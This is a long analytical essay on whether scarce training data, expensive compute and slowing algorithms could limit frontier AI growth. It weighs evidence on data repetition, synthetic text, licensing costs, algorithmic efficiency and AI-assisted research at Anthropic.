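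These dates have moved before. According to Fortune (2024), the first version of the study projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Researchers have since found that well-filtered web pages can produce better models than hand-picked collections, and that repeating text during training does little harm.

The published sizes of training sets have also fallen below the trend of 2.7-fold growth a year. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov cites 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from spring 2025. At the trend rate, 40 trillion would have grown to about 200 trillion by the end of 2026. But DeepSeek's largest model and Reflection's Beam, both from 2026, used fewer tokens than Llama 4 Scout. This could be an early sign of scarcity, or developers may prefer better text to more text. The leading companies keep the size of their training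 sets secret, so the published figures can't show which explanation is right.

### When a training run would need all of it

Under the old rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs D = 20N tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, which gives

D = √(20 × C / 6) ≈ √(3.3 × C)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 58 trillion. A run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use the entire effective stock of 300 trillion.

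Current models need more text than this. Nesov cites measurements showing that a mixture of experts does best with more tokens per active parameter than an ordinary model. The best ratio is about three times as high if the model uses one in eight of its experts at a time, and about six times as high if it uses one in 32. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model, and Nesov multiplies that figure to get 120 and 240 for the two mixtures. Beam's ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter.

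| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed at 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens needed at 10²⁷ FLOP | Text lasts to, read once (80 trillion) | Text lasts to, with repetition (300 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 120 | 45 trillion | 141 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 240 | 63 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 | 129 trillion | 408 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

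The largest current training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If they use 240 tokens per active parameter, they already need nearly all the good text on the web, even using each text only once. With repetition, a developer now at 10²⁶ FLOP whose training compute grows fivefold a year would run out of text in about two years at that ratio, and in about three and a half years at 20 tokens per parameter.

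If spending levels off soon, running out of text is a much smaller concern. With flat budgets, compute per run would rise only 1.4-fold a year, and the need for text would rise by the square root of that, or about 18 percent a year. The two years would become more than nine, and the three and a half years almost 17.

If the text ran out and nothing replaced it, pretraining would still improve, but the gains would shrink gradually and the slowdown would become severe. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would remove about 15 percent of the reducible loss instead of the usual 30, and the next would remove about 8 percent.

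### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repetition costs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula:

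effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of readings after the first. By this formula, four readings of a text are worth 3.7 times as much as one, and 16 readings are worth 10.5 times as much. The total never exceeds 16 times the value of one reading, however many times the text is repeated.

Too much repetition does harm, because the model starts to memorise its training text. The formula leaves this out. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that about a quarter of its repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single reading of the same text would have given. A second reading was nearly always worthwhile, with each token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five readings in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter,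 and after about ten in runs with 300.

That result favors developers who train small models for a long time, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. The paper extrapolates that four passes over the data suit a model of about 3 billion parameters at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and that fewer passes suit larger models.

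Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to the methods used. Qin and colleagues infer the value of a repeated token from a fitted formula, in which a tiny error in loss can produce a large error in value. Chai and Xiong take the value directly from measured runs, which seems better. But their main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters and those of Qin and colleagues at 600 million, so neither set of results is a safe guide to a frontier model.

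The two teams do agree that repeating a fixed amount of text helps larger models less. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

Developers can get more out of scarce text if they have compute to spare. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They made two main changes to the usual method. They used up to 30 times the normal weight decay, which discourages memorising by constantly pulling the parameters towards zero, and they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models.

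Extrapolating to unlimited compute, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text as the combination to reach the same loss. The usual method already repeated its data, so this gain is on top of the gain from repetition. Running many models at once would be expensive for customers, but the team distilled eight models into one and kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. In further training on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion.

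Hiding random words in the training text gives a smaller gain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

Much of the fivefold saving found at 200 million tokens may disappear at the scale of recent training sets, which contain tens of trillions. Even a twofold saving would help, because the need for text rises only with the square root of compute. Doubling the effective stock of text would therefore allow training compute to grow fourfold, which would delay the data limit by about ten months at recent growth rates.

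### Text written by AI

Developers can also have AI models write training text. The best-known objection is model collapse. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, the text becomes more and more uniform and unrealistic.

When language models train on text written by earlier models, rare features of the language disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses some unusual construction, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by its predecessor. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of those sentences contains the construction. If none does, the new model never learns it, and neither do its successors. If every model also trains on the original human text, it can always learn the construction again. Several groups, including Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues,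 found that mixing in human text limits the damage.

Theorists have since described a "strong" form of collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its training set grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) discusses this result but also describes ways synthetic data can help. It analyzes linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model, so experiments on real models are better evidence.

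Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on AI-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. Models trained on the textbooks showed signs of collapse, but those trained on the rephrased text did not.

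A frontier developer would probably gain less than the 5- to 10-fold speed-up. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning the text, which the leading companies already do in other ways.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewritten text with a carefully filtered dataset. They generated over a trillion tokens of rewritten text in various formats and trained models on an equal mix of this and original text. Turning web pages into mathematical word problems raised the average test score from 13.8 to 15.3. The gain is useful but modest, and some of it may come from the choice of tests, since two of the six categories were mathematics and tables.

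Synthetic text is also cheap to make. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters rewrote pages about as well as one with 27 billion, and they generated text at as little as one-thirtieth the cost of earlier methods.

However, rephrasing adds few new facts, which limits how far it can extend a fixed stock of text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each document 32 times. This had the same benefit as 1.48 times as much real text, and further rewriting would probably have added little. Lengthening each document with AI-written explanations of how one passage leads to the next raised the benefit to the equivalent of 1.80 times as much. The model that wrote the synthetic text had learned from far more than the experiment's 200 million tokens, so it may have passed on some of its own knowledge.

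Studies disagree about how well synthetic text works for larger models. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing stops helping once models reach around 7 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. But *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which covers models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, concludes that the safe share of synthetic text rises with model size. Developers evidently find synthetic text worthwhile, since K2-Horizon's training data includes trillions of synthetic tokens.

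Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times, and the developer can keep only the correct solutions. Checking adds information the model didn't have, which rephrasing existing text cannot do. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own. A shortage of human text therefore matters much less for mathematics and programming than the general figures suggest.

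### Images, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and the videos to about 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered text would make the stock about four times as large and delay its exhaustion by a little under two years at recent growth rates. Epoch AI thinks the increase could be tenfold or more, which would mean a delay of almost three years. Both estimates depend on how many text tokens an image or video is equivalent to, which nobody has a good way to measure.

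It is also unclear how much training on video helps a model write software or a legal brief. The evidence that skills carry over between prose and code is better. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language.

A lot of text also sits in places that search engines don't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the exhaustion of training text by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously breach privacy, and no single company could obtain all of it. Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying ten million people to type eight hours a day, which would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

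### What expert data and RL tasks cost

It makes more sense to pay experts for RL environments, software in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. That is a lot of money for data, but Anthropic spent nearly ten times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

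Prices vary a lot with the task, but a rough calculation shows where costs are heading. Assume that an expert costs $100 an hour and has to solve each task once to confirm that it can be done:

| Length of task | Expert time per task | Cost of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $200 | $2 million |
| 27 hours | $2,700 | $27 million |
| 270 hours | $27,000 | $270 million |

Building the environment and the scoring would add to this cost, perhaps several times over. The cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, and the length of tasks that models can do has been growing about tenfold a year. If developers need 10,000 new tasks each year at the limit of their models' ability, the cost would reach billions of dollars within about three years.

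Longer tasks also take longer to make. An expert can't finish a 270-hour task in less than about seven working weeks, whatever the pay. METR has already run into this problem on a small scale, and in early 2026 it had to estimate the human times for most of its longest tasks.

AI models could do much of this work themselves. They probably will for programming, since existing software projects contain many problems that already have tests. They may not be ready to do it in other fields, judging by the useless test designs that METR got from them in November 2026.

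### Copyright, licences and blocked crawlers

Developers don't have a legal right to use text just because it is on the web. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

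Whether developers can buy books or must license them greatly affects the supply of text. A typical book has about 100,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens is about ten million books. These would cost $200 million at $20 a copy, which a leading company can easily afford, but $30 billion at $3,000 each. Other courts may disagree with Judge Alsup, and a rule that developers need a licence for every work would make books far less useful as a source of new text.

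Website owners have also started to charge for access or refuse it. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. But developers still have the pages they collected earlier, so blocking mostly affects new material.

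GO-Science warns that restricted access to data could concentrate the market among companies that can afford to pay. Such concentration seems more likely than a general slowdown. A start-up may be unable to pay for licences or lawsuits that hardly affect the budget of OpenAI or Google, and the large companies determine how fast the frontier advances.

### The work nobody publishes

In its Slow Burn scenario, GO-Science attributes the slowdown partly to scarce, low-quality data about specialised work. It says this could hold models back in healthcare, science and public administration. The web contains millions of programs and the discussions that led to them, but very few complete records of how an insurer settled a difficult claim or how a ministry drafted a budget.

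Employers have some of these records, but the records are often confidential and tend to omit what a model would most need to learn. A file may show which supplier a manager chose, but not the phone call that led the manager to rule out the others. The result of the choice may take years to appear, so it can't provide a quick reward signal for reinforcement learning.

Some scientific fields also lack training data. GO-Science points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't simply be copied in fields with much less data. AlphaFold learned from databases of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

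Companies can collect such data by putting AI agents to work in offices and hospitals and recording what happens, including people's corrections. This depends on customers trusting the developer with their records and on the agents being good enough to be worth using. Collection will probably be fast in customer service, which has many short cases with clear outcomes, and slow in work such as corporate strategy.

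### Which shortage binds at the end of 2026

A shortage of public text is not yet limiting frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, so even at 240 tokens per active parameter, the web would have had enough good text to train them without repetition. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, although there was hardly more human text to train on than the year before. The largest runs may already have to repeat text, but repeating it a few times does little harm.

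If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could have to rely much more on synthetic data, video or more efficient training sometime between 2028 and 2030. Each has worked in experiments, mostly on small models, and developers can combine them. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would stall progress. That estimate still seems about right for general text.

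A lack of data on specialised work is more likely to be limiting models today. It would help explain why they have improved most in mathematics and programming, and why they do much worse on ordinary office tasks than on benchmarks. But this evidence is indirect, because the same pattern would appear if the data existed and nobody knew how to score the work. Under either explanation, growth of ten to twenty percent a year is plausible in fields where records are private and results take years to appear, even while models that write software improve several-fold.

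## Whether better algorithms and AI-run research offset the limits

Expensive chips and scarce text can hold frontier AI to ten or twenty percent a year only if algorithms nearly stop improving as well. Whitfill and colleagues found that a model's time horizon rises roughly as effective compute to the power 0.454. If algorithms kept improving at a steady rate whatever happened to compute, the time horizon would grow each year as follows:

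| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth with compute frozen | Growth with flat budgets and chips improving 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% |
| 1.2-fold | 9% | 27% |
| 2-fold | 37% | 60% |
| 3-fold | 65% | 92% |
| 6-fold | 126% | 163% |

If budgets stay flat, a forecast of 20 percent allows algorithms to improve by only about 7 percent a year. They have been improving several-fold a year, so the forecaster needs a reason to expect such a large slowdown. One possible reason is that algorithms improve mainly because compute grows. However, AI systems have started to do some of the research.

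### How researchers estimate efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and credit algorithms with the rest.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla scaling law and let every parameter and every token become more valuable as methods improved:

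effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(h × years)

They then fitted the rates g and h to the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up. If the value of a parameter and the value of a token each doubled every 17 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight and a half months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14. This means efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Methods that make each token more valuable also ease the data shortage.

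The total gain over those eleven years was about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues mention a criticism that could cut the total by a factor of ten. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of methods from that of compute. But even a 2,200-fold gain would mean that algorithms improved 2.0-fold a year, which is far too fast for a slow-growth forecast.

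The threefold figure is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark results to put models on a common scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Benchmark results reflect RL as well as pretraining, so this estimate may be higher partly because it counts more kinds of improvement.

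MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. This overstates progress if the first model to reach that level was inefficient, as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 probably were. For example, if the first model used ten times as much compute as it needed and methods improved sixfold over the next year, the next model to match it would appear 60 times as efficient. Sixfold would be the better figure for forecasting the frontier.

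### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Kaplan supported his view that algorithms now drive most progress by disclosing that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also thinks a developer that put no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

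If better algorithms made training six times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. The smaller run would cost a few hundred million dollars at recent prices, and less if chips kept getting cheaper, so the price of the final training run would not limit progress. A shortage of money could still slow a company's experiments and therefore its search for better methods.

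The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. In backslashN's thread, Nesov says Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, and he roughly estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. He had previously guessed about the same for the smaller Opus 4 models, but now considers about a quarter of that.

Such errors affect the efficiency estimates, because when outsiders overestimate compute, they underestimate how much algorithms contributed. If the fourfold error had built up over two years, the true yearly gain in efficiency would be twice the estimate.

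Anthropic had a political reason to publish its compute figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and since June the company has argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Its case is stronger if leading models fall below the current threshold. Publishing the figure also advertises its engineers' skill. However, IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he says publishing the figure helps competitors. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, so its figure deserves more weight than outside guesses.

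### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Some inventions help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose that reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.10) with an old method and C^(−0.12) with a new one, and that the two do equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

efficiency gain = (C / 10¹⁸)^0.2

| Compute used with the new method | Efficiency gain |
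|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1-fold |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 6.3-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 40-fold |

Even if nobody invents anything else, the gain from this one invention rises by 38 percent a year if training runs grow fivefold a year, but by only 7 percent if they grow 1.4-fold. After a slowdown from the first rate to the second, someone who compared each year's models with the old method would record a sharp drop in algorithmic progress, even if researchers were just as inventive as before.

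Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Their experiments and extrapolations account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two of the changes that depend on scale were replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which contributed 352-fold, and better balancing model size and data, which contributed 3.7-fold. The many smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested and together contributed less than tenfold. The gains also overlapped. In small models, multiplying the separate improvements over the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but combining them achieved only 7.9-fold.

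This is the best evidence that flat compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But a developer whose runs stop growing at 10²⁶ FLOP would still be training very large models, so in the example above it would get the whole 40-fold gain as soon as it adopted the new method and would miss only the later growth. Most of the transformer's benefit came as training runs grew, because they were far smaller when it appeared in 2017. A method invented at today's scale would give much more of its benefit immediately.

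Davidson expects the loss to be modest for a similar reason. In his hypothetical example, a year without more compute still brings about three-quarters of the usual progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is consistent with this view but not conclusive, because the company has not said how fast its own training runs grew.

Such methods may still be harder to find without more compute. A team that can run only small experiments may reject a method that would work very well in a large run.

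### AI systems that do AI research

AI could compensate for scarce compute by choosing experiments better or by getting more out of each one. Anthropic has published the most evidence on this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, puts the share in March at 1 percent. It adds that people and AI worked together on more than 90 percent of the research, and that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

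These figures measure who did the work, not how fast the models improved. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Even if Claude finished its 26 percent instantly, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast unless AI also sped up the other 74 percent. Anthropic also has reasons to present the change as dramatic, because it sells these models and its chief executive is campaigning for a slower pace at the frontier.

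Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that gives every new model the same task: making the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

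That result did not fully carry over to full-scale models. Agents can run huge numbers of small experiments, each using little compute, but researchers can learn little from them about methods that work only in large runs. AI may therefore help most with the research that compute limits least.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is more directly relevant, and it comes from outside the company. METR spent more than eleven weeks there and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

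Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but the missing evidence makes that share hard to judge. nostalgebraist's alternative explanation, that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI did, remains possible.

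Anthropic's public statements were, if anything, more cautious than METR's. In August it said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the indicators in it. A twofold speed-up is an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 may already have crossed it. Anthropic therefore had reasons to understate AI's effect as well as to exaggerate it.

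The scores that Kaplan published in December also suggest rapid progress. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 175.8 on the company's capability index in August and 186.3 in November. That is a gain of 10.5 points in three months, compared with about 14 points a year for the frontier on Epoch AI's similar index. Three months is a short period, but these scores show no sign of a slowdown.

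### Doubts about the speed-up

Writing code faster may do little to speed up AI research as a whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's bottleneck has moved to human code review. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish also limits the gain.

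In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) makes the broader sceptical case that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, including compute for experiments, and that ideas get harder to find. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. If each improvement leads to another that is a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on, the whole chain adds only 11 to 25 percent to the original improvement.

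If Naam is right, AI-run research can't make up for a serious shortage of compute. But his estimate comes from a model whose results depend heavily on how one measures progress, and METR's benchmark evidence suggests a much larger effect. Naam is known as a technology optimist, so he has no obvious wish to find slow progress. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, but he disagrees with people who expect a sudden explosion.

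### How much compute AI labour could replace

Tadepalli's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to add to research labour. If research compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, labour's annual growth factor would have to be 2.6 times as large to keep software progress at the same pace. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, so human and AI labour together would have to grow about 4.2-fold a year.

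In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Their total gain from AI by then would therefore offset about one year of flat budgets, and models would have to provide another increase of that size for each further year.

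This is demanding but conceivable. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a fixed budget could pay for several times as many AI workers each year. Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. It is less clear whether extra agents would keep adding useful work when people have to choose their tasks and check the results.

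Whether better algorithms and AI-run research offset the limits depends on whether AI acquires good research judgment. Anthropic showed its models 129 real research sessions, each up to the point just before the researcher took a wrong turn, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64 percent. The comparison favors the models because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. The improvement over five months is more informative, but the test did not measure how well the models choose which problems to work on.

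Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might never produce such judgment, and that progress could then level off until somebody found a new approach. It considers this unlikely because no ability it can measure has leveled off yet. Even then, people could keep directing a growing number of agents, so algorithms would probably keep improving for a while. Growth would fall to ten to twenty percent a year only if compute leveled off and good ideas ran out at about the same time.
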